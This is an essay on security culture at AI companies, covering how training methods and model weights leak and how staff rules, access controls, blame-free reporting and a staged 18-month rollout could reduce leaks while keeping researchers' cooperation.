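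An AI researcher who tells a friend how to stop a data-loading program from crashing makes a sensible trade. Explaining a method that halves the cost of training is a terrible trade for the company, but it may still be good for the researcher, who gets the friend's gratitude and perhaps a job offer. The company also can't control where the information goes next, and one careless person along the way could be enough for a foreign intelligence service to get it.

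Silicon Valley may owe some of its success to this kind of exchange. As summarized by Salon (1997), AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* argues that the Valley's technology companies overtook those around Boston because the Valley's engineers changed jobs often and shared information. A comparison of two regions can't rule out other causes, but a company that bans all such conversation should expect to lose some of its benefits.

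### The AI social scene

AI researchers at rival companies have many chances to trade information. In San Francisco, some share houses, and many go to the same parties and conferences. In the *Lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a spy need only "go to any SF party or look through the office windows". OpenAI had dismissed him that spring over an alleged leak. By his account, he had shared a planning document with outside researchers to get feedback. He therefore has a grievance against OpenAI as well as first-hand knowledge of it.

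Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, makes similar claims. Its chief executive told The Washington Times (2024) that people at AI companies worked on their laptops at Starbucks. Gladstone also heard of a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. The newspaper heard that story third-hand, and Gladstone wouldn't name the companies. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

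Gladstone's best evidence is first-hand. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its team says it was receiving updates on companies' private training runs as early as 2020, when its members were independent researchers. The report also recommends assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of every US AI company. This much bigger claim rests on how easy theft would be and on a former defense official's opinion. Gladstone and Aschenbrenner both want the government to take a large role in AI security, so they have some reason to describe the companies' own efforts as hopeless.

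Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in June 2025, describes a more secretive company. Engineers couldn't discuss their projects in detail with outsiders, and OpenAI split its Slack into workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. Yet Windows Central reports that he often saw news in the press before OpenAI announced it to staff. Investors and business partners may have leaked some of it, but the strict rules clearly hadn't stopped people from talking.

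### Sorting information into classes

Researchers can't protect secrets if they don't know which facts are secret. Four classes are probably enough, because people won't remember ten.

| Class | Examples | Who may know |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Published papers, released tools | Anyone |
| Internal | Most code, ordinary bug fixes | All staff |
| Restricted | Customer data, launch dates, unfixed security flaws | Named teams |
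| Secret | The method behind a large unpublished gain, early results of the next big training run | Named people |

Details of unfixed security flaws belong on the list because a thief could use them to decide where to start. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that testers had found a flaw that could let any employee copy model weights undetected. The company had recorded it in internal documents and Slack, and he says it stayed unfixed for months.

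The main drawback of classes is the time people spend choosing labels and asking for access. When classes fail, it is usually because staff label too many documents secret, since nobody gets in trouble for doing so, and then stop taking the label seriously. To prevent this, each secret could have an owner, and its label could drop to "internal" after six months unless the owner gives a reason to renew it. The aerospace engineers did something similar informally.

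### Invited channels and access by project

If a company with 1,500 employees restricts a channel about a new training method to the 40 who work on it, an intruder with a random employee's login will probably be unable to read it. But someone outside the group who tried the same idea last year won't know to tell the team that it failed. The company can recover some of this feedback by giving all staff a list that shows only each project's general topic and a person to ask.

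People often stay in an invite-only channel after they leave the project, so membership needs to expire automatically. Others find access too slow and start a group chat on their own phones, where the company can't protect what they share. Each channel therefore needs an owner who answers access requests the same day.

AI assistants make old permissions more dangerous. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* explains that a connected assistant can search any channel its user can read, and in some workspaces can search by meaning as well as by keyword. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that many people there connect ChatGPT to Slack. Someone who takes over such an account can ask for recent ideas that made training cheaper without knowing which channels to read. The company should therefore close secret channels to general assistants, at least until it can limit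 what each assistant retrieves.

Limiting access by project applies the same restriction to code, documents and meetings. It protects a method even from trusted colleagues who might mention it by accident, but it hinders research more than a closed channel does because researchers can't easily combine work from two projects. It fails when the boundaries are too wide or too narrow, as OpenAI discovered.

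### OpenAI's "information tenting"

OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces part of a Financial Times report. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. One person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous".

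OpenAI cleared staff for individual projects, a practice that became known as "information tenting". The best-known example was the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. SiliconANGLE reports that staff scanned their fingerprints to enter sensitive labs, and that OpenAI physically disconnected some of its systems from outside networks. Other internal systems could connect to the internet only with explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this rule as a way to protect model weights.

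None of this would stop distillation, since anyone can collect answers from a public product. OpenAI added separate measures against that. The DeepSeek episode seems mainly to have given the company a reason to speed up changes it already wanted. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it wasn't responding to any specific breach.

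OpenAI reportedly later eased the all-or-nothing access that had annoyed staff, letting more people see the parts they needed without the rest. City AM reports slower collaboration and frustrated teams, but nobody has published figures on how much the tents slowed work or whether leaks fell. All these accounts rely on one newspaper report with unnamed sources, so repetition by other outlets adds little evidence. French-Owen's team built and launched the coding tool Codex in seven weeks, which is some evidence that work could still move quickly. However, the tents may slow a product team less than researchers who need ideas from several projects.

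Leaders can quickly undo this kind of work. In August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI released o1, which was code-named Strawberry, Sam Altman posted a photo of strawberries online, and many people took it as a hint. The photo revealed no technical details, but an employee who couldn't mention Strawberry to the person at the next desk might reasonably have wondered why that rule existed.

OpenAI has continued to tighten its controls. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems. The restrictions were meant to contain its models, though narrower permissions usually limit people too. That autumn it dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers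 accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). When OpenAI disclosed the recorder in its conference room, some former employees told reporters that they weren't surprised (AsiaOne). Some of them may have left before the tents went up, so their reaction is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of its current habits.

### Cafés, visitors and strangers

A company can ban secret work in public places outright, because someone at the next table can overhear a call or photograph a screen. The ban is hardest on people who care for children or live far away. It fails if the office has nowhere private to talk, because staff will take their calls on the street, so the company should install soundproof booths first. Inexpensive film on the office windows stops people from looking in, which was Aschenbrenner's other complaint. For trips abroad, staff can borrow a laptop that has no access to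 secret projects. An employee whose training run fails during the trip will be tempted to ask a colleague to send the files, so each project needs someone who stays behind and can take over.

Visitors who aren't competitors are a bigger security risk than they seem. The steel managers von Hippel studied could turn away competitors, but equipment suppliers and customers also toured the plants, and suppliers were quick to spread what they saw. An AI company's chip suppliers and data contractors are in a similar position. The company can reduce the risk by escorting visitors and meeting them away from research desks, but suppliers still need to know something about a problem to be much help with it.

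Guidance on dealing with strangers should cover more than recruiters. Consultancies pay specialists for an hour's conversation on behalf of clients the specialists may never meet, and a company can forbid its staff to take paid calls about its field. The guidance should apply to everyone equally. City AM notes that much of Silicon Valley's technical talent is of Asian descent, and that fear of espionage has already led to awkward conversations. If staff think reporting an odd approach will cast suspicion on a Chinese colleague, many won't report it.

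Conversations between friends are harder to control, because no company can sensibly tell its researchers to move out of a shared house. It can ask them to lock their screens and take work calls elsewhere. It can also give them a stock reply, such as "I don't talk about unreleased work", to use for boring projects as well as exciting ones. Otherwise, friends could infer from a refusal that there is something to find out. Staff can still discuss published papers, public models and office gossip, which is most of what people want to talk about. They will sometimes reveal too much despite having the stock reply, particularly late at night. They need to be able to tell the security team the next morning without losing their jobs, so that the company at least knows which method has leaked.

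### Talks, papers and posts

Before someone gives a talk or submits a paper, a colleague who understands the work can check whether it would save a rival more than a few weeks of work. This protects methods where they would reach the most people. But researchers build careers on publications, and some will leave if approval takes months. A deadline of five working days for the review would help, as would delaying publication to a set date instead of refusing it. The review can also miss a leak, since a speaker with harmless slides may answer a clever question too fully. Speakers could rehearse how to handle questions they shouldn't answer.

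Social media needs a simpler rule, which is not to hint at unreleased results. Executives have to follow it first. It will be unpopular at a company that "runs on twitter vibes", as French-Owen put it (quoted by Thubron in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*).

AI companies should usually share safety findings. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies sharing what they know about the hazards of dioxin, and AI companies likewise benefit if a rival avoids a dangerous mistake. Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to hide bad news. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to criticize it isn't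 very independent. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance on a short list of technical details to leave out, and let a third party settle disputes.

### If ideas leak anyway

Many researchers think all this effort gains only a few months, because people change jobs and rivals rediscover things. Some evidence supports them. In *Localization of knowledge and the mobility of engineers in regional networks*, Almeida and Kogut used semiconductor patents to study how engineers' moves between companies relate to the spread of knowledge, and found that knowledge stayed within the region mainly in places like Silicon Valley. DeepSeek also published three techniques that, according to Gladstone, made its training more than ten times as efficient. Gladstone cites them to show how valuable such secrets are, but they are equally good evidence that a Chinese company can develop them itself.

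Aschenbrenner replies that trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour. AI companies would find this harder, because trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, and California law makes it hard to hold a researcher to such an agreement. He argues more convincingly that only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea.

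The size of that group greatly affects how soon a method leaks through departures. Suppose 15% of a company's 1,200 technical staff leave each year, and one leaver in ten joins a rival and explains the method there. If all 1,200 know the method, this happens 18 times a year, so the first leak comes after about three weeks on average. If only 40 know it, the first leak takes 20 months on average. A rival may well have found the method independently by then, so cutting the group to 20 people would add little protection.

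Delaying rivals' access to better training methods by even a few months can be worth a lot of money. If these methods halve the cost of training a given model every eight months, a rival that gets them L months late must spend 2^(L/8) times as much to match that model.

| Delay before rivals get the methods | Cost of matching a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|
| 2 months | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | $1.7 billion |
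| 12 months | $2.8 billion |

These figures are upper limits, since they assume the rival discovers nothing for itself. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cite estimates from 2025 that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. Four extra months would be about half of a lead that size. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months means a race with no time for that work.

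Secrecy also slows the company that practices it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow safety research and all other work. Aschenbrenner answers that keeping an edge while working at 90% speed is better than having everything stolen. That is true, but there are other possibilities. If secrecy adds four months to the company's lead once, but the company loses five weeks a year by working a tenth slower, a rival that does its own research would make up the four months in a little over three years. A rival that depends on copying can't catch up this way, because it slows down when the company does. Broad secrecy is therefore much easier to justify when the threat is theft than when it is a competitor with its own ideas.

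Applying strict rules to only a few people avoids most of this problem. If a tenth of researchers work under them and the slowdown shrinks in proportion, the company loses less than four days a year. The actual loss would be somewhat higher, since those researchers are probably its best.

Information justifies this effort if it is hard to rediscover, valuable to a rival and easy to pass on in conversation. Details of a new training method usually qualify, as do results showing which of several expensive approaches works. The general direction of research doesn't qualify, because too many people know it and job advertisements reveal it. Ordinary fixes don't qualify either, and researchers should remain free to share them. When a rival publishes a method on the secret list, its owner should remove it from the list that day and tell the people who have been keeping it secret.

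## Planning the order of changes and keeping staff cooperation

A researcher can easily tolerate leaving a phone outside a meeting room or waiting five days for approval to give a talk, but may start looking for ways around all the rules if the company introduces ten like these in the same month. To make new habits last, the company has to decide how much effort to ask of its staff, and in what order.

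### Why staff avoid rules

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed a rule's drawbacks and benefits for themselves, and its effects on the company. *The Compliance Budget* concludes that people will put up with only so much effort for security and comply less after that point, so a company should budget this effort and use it for the rules that matter most.

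Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is, or whether people reach a limit rather than gradually losing patience. The budget probably shrinks before a deadline. The idea is still useful because it implies that a company can improve security by removing a rule. For example, a company that stops requiring monthly password changes can ask staff for something more valuable instead.

Employees who break security rules may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational. All of them understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But when the official rules didn't fit their work, many invented their own protections, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security.

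| Problem | What staff did instead | People who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools blocked their work | Used unapproved methods, such as asking a sender to disguise a file's type | 43 |
| Too many passwords | Wrote them down, then tried to protect the paper | 37 |
| Slow approval of new accounts | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
| Slow remote connection | Kept copies of files on a laptop | 12 |

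One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it. Another employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it. That is better than leaving them there, but anyone who finds the stick may be able to recover them.

The interviews show that conscientious people use these workarounds, but the counts don't measure how common each one was across the company, because the interviewees were the first people to answer a company newsletter. The interviews also suggest that rules change as they pass through a company. Fifty-seven people described learning about security from their manager or colleagues, but none of the three managers interviewed had received any security training. At an AI company, a research lead who thinks a rule is silly will probably teach the team to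 ignore it.

Eight people felt that the company had ignored their concerns, and people who expect to be ignored eventually stop complaining. A security team therefore can't assume that a new rule works just because nobody complains about it. It would do better to treat each workaround as a sign of a fault. If researchers share logins because accounts take weeks to arrive, the company should first provide accounts within a day. It can then fairly insist that nobody shares logins.

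### What predicts compliance

The obvious alternative is to punish people who break the rules. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 studies of whether employees follow security policies and calculated how strongly each of 17 factors correlated with compliance. These are some of the results, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means people comply less.

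| Factor | Strength of relationship |
|---|---|
| A favorable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that people who matter to them expect it | 0.54 |
| Visible commitment from top management | 0.47 |
| Likelihood of getting caught | 0.41 |
| Effort that complying takes | −0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

If we read these coefficients as ordinary correlations, attitude accounts for about a third of the variation in compliance, and the severity of punishment accounts for about 1%. Severity mattered even less for policies on specific behavior, such as updating antivirus software, where its coefficient was 0.04.

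The high figure for attitude is less impressive than it looks, because 21 of the 25 studies asked about intentions and the other four relied on people's own reports of whether they complied. *Conceptual inconsistencies in variable definitions and measurement items within ISP non-/compliance research*, a review of 36 studies, found that researchers define the same factor differently and sometimes word their questions vaguely, which may explain why their results conflict. Cram and colleagues have since extended their analysis to 95 papers and criticize the theories behind much of this research.

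The weak result for punishment is more believable, partly because *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context* also found only a weak link between sanctions and secure behavior. Punishment also works poorly when most people break a rule, because the company can't punish them all and staff soon realize the threat is empty. A company will probably get more from making a rule easier to follow, or from checking compliance more often, than from a harsher penalty. None of this applies to someone like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's secrets on purpose, because surveys of ordinary employees provide very little evidence about what deters a thief.

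### Blame-free reporting and where it stops

Punishment can also do harm, because people who expect it keep quiet about what they did. Blame-free reporting, in which the company doesn't punish people who promptly report honest mistakes, is meant to prevent this.

The protection should not cover recklessness or concealment. Someone is reckless if they know that an action is seriously dangerous and do it anyway without a good reason. For example, it is reckless to switch off a laptop's encryption despite a warning because it is slowing down experiments, whereas leaving the laptop in a taxi and reporting it within the hour is an honest mistake. Concealment includes deleting messages, lying to an investigator or waiting a month to see whether anyone notices. People who conceal a mistake should lose the protection even if the mistake was innocent, and this should apply to executives too. Joseph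 Sullivan, an executive at Uber, was convicted for hiding a breach.

American aviation has made a similar distinction for decades. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it generally waives the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI company could copy this separation of roles by letting staff report mistakes to someone other than their own manager.

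Workarounds are harder to protect from punishment than mistakes, because an engineer who borrows a login does it on purpose. But if the company protects only mistakes, staff are unlikely to tell it about shadow security. It could protect anyone who reports a workaround for the first time, on condition that they stop once the company has given them a usable alternative. Investigators still have to check what happened, because a spy could report a theft as a careless mistake. They may also have to reduce someone's access after a third lost laptop, and should explain that this isn't a penalty.

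The best evidence for blame-free methods comes from workplace safety. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), a report for the FAA, describes a program at part of the Union Pacific Railroad. The railroad had a strict chain of command and punished people for accidents. Under the program, workers watched each other's work and exchanged feedback without blame. Workers and managers looked together for the causes of unsafe habits, and managers learned to encourage safety without discipline. Unsafe behavior fell by 80%, and derailments and other incidents fell by 81%. Workers and managers also came to trust each other more.

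These are large improvements, but the program changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the absence of blame contributed. The program also began after a series of prominent accidents, and because runs of bad luck usually end on their own, part of the improvement might have happened anyway. A similar program at an Amtrak site failed to change the culture.

Results from hospitals are mixed as well. Beckel and colleagues describe a review of 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to speak up. Courses alone often failed, while video messages in which senior staff supported speaking up improved attitudes and behavior. In another study, nursing teams whose members felt safe speaking up reported more treatment errors, probably because they hid fewer. An AI company that introduces blame-free reporting should therefore expect the number of reports to rise, and should tell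 its board beforehand that the increase is a good sign.

### What research finds about change over time

da Veiga and Martins ran their four surveys of an international financial institution in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2013, a longer period than most studies cover. The average culture score rose from 3.89 to 4.10 out of 5, and the share of favorable answers rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. The company grew from 3,927 to 8,220 people over the same period, so its scores improved while it more than doubled in size. That is encouraging for an AI company, although the financial institution took seven years to grow that much.

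More than half of the improvement came in the first year. The average scores across the eight dimensions that appeared in all four surveys were 3.89, 4.00, 4.04 and 4.09. Six of the eight hardly changed between 2007 and 2010. A company that sees a big jump after its first year shouldn't assume that the next year will bring another.

The study had no similar company without the program for comparison, so it can't show that the program caused the rise. Da Veiga and Martins attribute much of it to training, which 24% of respondents had received in 2006 and 73% in 2013. Trained people scored higher in both years, but their average rose only from 4.09 to 4.15, while the average for untrained people rose from 3.83 to 3.96. Perhaps untrained staff picked up habits from their colleagues, or perhaps everyone was becoming more careful about data in those years. More concretely, the share of staff who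 knew of colleagues sharing passwords fell from 20.6% to 13.5%.

Other gains disappear quickly. Beckel and colleagues describe a program that trained nursing home supervisors to support their staff's family lives. Staff followed safety rules better after six months, but not after twelve. The effects lasted longer in Zohar's experiment, which gave supervisors at a maintenance center weekly feedback. The share of their conversations with workers that were about safety rose from 9% to about 58%, and was still at that level five months after the feedback ended. This is probably because Zohar changed something supervisors did every day, though two studies in different industries aren't enough to be sure.

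Companies rarely test one change at a time, so it is hard to measure the effect of each by comparing before and after. Andrew Hale and colleagues noted this problem in their 2010 comparison of safety projects at Dutch companies. The successful projects tended to have an energetic coordinator and to get workers and their managers talking constructively, but companies where people already talk to each other may find any project easier.

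Managers often use staged models to plan change. The psychologist Kurt Lewin described three stages in the 1940s, in which an organization "unfreezes" its old habits, changes them, and "refreezes" the new ones so that they last. John Kotter, a Harvard professor, published an eight-step model in the 1990s, in which leaders create urgency, form a coalition, develop a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, achieve early wins, build on them, and make the changes part of the culture.

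The evidence for both Lewin's and Kotter's models is thin. Lewin sketched his stages in a few paragraphs, and later writers turned them into a model. Kotter drew his steps from watching companies. Later research supports several of those steps individually, but nobody seems to have properly tested the whole sequence against another one. Kotter's last step seems wise, since Microsoft drifted far after 2002 and the software group that Poller and colleagues studied changed its routines little after a workshop. Lewin's refreezing stage suits startups poorly because a company that doubles in 18 months has no stable period in which to refreeze.

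Consultants often say that 70% of change programs fail. An early source is Michael Hammer and James Champy's 1993 book on redesigning companies, which gave 50% to 70% as an "unscientific estimate" for one kind of project. In 2011, the researcher Mark Hughes examined several well-known versions of the claim and found no valid evidence for any of them. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would depend on whether partial successes count as failures, such as when a company gives everyone a security key but can't stop people from gossiping.

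Kate R of the NCSC writes that building a good security culture isn't quick and never really finishes. *Developing a cyber security culture* (Uchendu, Nurse and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten years of research and concludes that building such a culture requires detailed knowledge of the organization and its employees. A company can therefore use another company's plan only as a starting point.

### A plan for growing from 1,500 to 3,000 people

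Suppose an AI company expects to grow from 1,500 people to 3,000 in 18 months. If new rules take ten extra minutes of everyone's day, the company loses 250 hours of work a day at its current size. That is like losing about 31 full-time employees, when the whole security team might have 43. At 3,000 people, the loss doubles to about 62. The company should calculate this loss before it announces any rules, because most of the time is lost by employees outside the security team that writes them.

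The plan below limits disruption by starting with changes that staff will barely notice. The times are guesses, and the company should replace them with its own measurements.

| Months | Changes | Extra time per person | Total cost at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Security keys, weights moved to guarded servers, soundproof booths, narrow access for new hires | About none | About none |
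| 5 to 10 | Removing access that existing staff don't need | 2 minutes a day for 2,200 people | 73 hours a day, or 9 full-time people |
| 11 to 18 | Closed channels, reviews of talks, and phone-free rooms for secret projects | 20 minutes a day for 300 people, on top of the 2 minutes for all 3,000 | 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time people |

In the first four months, the security team starts with security keys, which save people time because they are quicker than typing codes. It can also abolish a few useless rules, which gives staff some evidence that it will listen later. New hires get only the access their team needs from their first day. This is much easier than taking access away from people who already have it. By the end of month 18, at least half of the staff will have joined under the new rules. But new hires will borrow their colleagues' logins if their own access is too narrow,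 and may resent longer-serving staff who can see everything, so the company can't leave the two groups on different rules for long.

**In months five to ten**, the company first removes permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, which few people will miss, and then access that people use but don't need. The table's figure of two minutes a day is based on each person making two access requests a month and losing about 20 minutes on each. With 2,200 people, that is 4,400 requests a month. If each takes an approver five minutes, the company needs about two and a half full-time people to answer them. It should have those people in place before it removes anything.

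The company could also choose at random which teams go first, except for those that handle model weights, which shouldn't wait. If half of the remaining teams lose their extra access in month five and the others in month seven, the company can compare the two groups for two months. The financial institution had no such comparison group.

Rules about what people may tell each other come last, in months eleven to eighteen, because they burden staff the most and depend most on goodwill. If all 3,000 employees spent 20 minutes a day on these rules, the company would lose 1,000 hours a day, or the work of 125 people. Applying them to only 300 people would reduce the loss to 100 hours a day.

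This plan has a serious problem, which is that it leaves the company's best methods exposed to foreign intelligence services for ten months. The company can reduce the risk by immediately applying the strict rules to the 40 or so people who work on its most valuable secret. This takes about 13 hours of their combined time a day, and they can find faults in the rules before 300 people have to follow them. They should also help write the rules. Beckel and colleagues describe two Danish plants where workers and supervisors designed their own safety projects with researchers' help, and where attitudes to safety improved afterwards.

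A company that will need shielded rooms and thorough vetting should start on both in the first month. It also has to train managers before each stage, since most staff will hear about the new rules from them.

### When to stop or reverse a step

A company under pressure will find reasons to keep a bad rule or abandon a good one, so it should decide in advance what would make it pause, and tell staff. These thresholds are a reasonable start.

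| Measure | When to pause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer access requests | More than one in ten take over a working day | Give back recently removed access until the approvers catch up |
| Extra minutes a day, from a weekly question to 50 random people | The average passes 5 minutes, or 30 on secret projects | Drop or simplify a rule before adding another |
| Borrowed logins, from interviews and system records | They increase in a team that has lost access | Give people their own accounts within a day |
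| Time to report a lost laptop | It rises for two months in a row | Find out whether someone got into trouble for reporting |
| Resignations among the 300 people on secret projects | 18 or more in three months | Ask the leavers why, and change the rule they mention most |

The last threshold allows for ordinary departures. If 15% of these people would leave in a normal year, the company should expect about 11 resignations in three months, and would see 18 or more by chance only about 4% of the time. With a smaller group, it would have to rely on interviews, because a couple of extra resignations could be due to chance.

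A company should never reverse some steps. If the new server for model weights is too slow, the company should fix it rather than let people copy the weights back to their own machines. Relaxing a sharing rule for a month, however, does limited harm and may show that the rule wasn't achieving much. Complaints alone are a poor reason to stop, because people complain about even good changes, and whether they follow a rule matters more than whether they like it.

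### Changing quickly after an incident or gradually

A theft or break-in can lead a company to abandon its 18-month plan and change everything in a few weeks. There are good reasons to do this. The intruder may still have access, and the same weakness may be open to others. Staff also understand why the new rules are needed, as Google's did after Operation Aurora, and leaders who were too busy for security now make time for it. This support may fade as people forget the incident, and if the changes are spread over 18 months, staff and leaders may no longer care by month six.

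Moving quickly can also cost less than the risk it removes. Suppose hurried rules waste an hour a day for all 1,500 people for two months, or about 63,000 hours. That is 34 years of one person's work, or $17 million at $500,000 a year. Suppose also that broad access carries a 12% yearly chance of a serious theft, and that moving quickly removes this risk ten months earlier, avoiding a 10% chance of theft. Moving quickly is then worth the cost if the theft would cost more than $170 million. Frontier model weights are probably worth more than that, but most internal documents aren't.

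Rules written in a hurry tend to be bad, which is one reason to change gradually. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that companies often write security policies in reaction to past failures, which protects them against attacks that resemble the last one. For example, after finding a recorder hidden in one conference room, a company will search all of them but may forget about its contractors' passwords. A sudden change also uses up staff's patience before anyone knows which rules are worth the trouble. A small trial might have exposed the problems with OpenAI's all-or-nothing project access sooner. If hundreds of people start working around new rules in the same week, the security team won't be able to tell a workaround from an attack.

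Researchers don't seem to have compared fast and gradual change directly. The right speed probably depends on what the company is changing. It can replace keys, cut off suspicious accounts and move model weights within days, because these steps need little cooperation. Changing how staff talk about their work depends on them agreeing with the rules, which an emergency order rarely achieves.

If leaders feel they must restrict conversation immediately, they can set each rule to expire after 30 days unless someone makes the case for renewing it. During those 30 days, the security team interviews the people the rule affects and measures how much time they lose to it.
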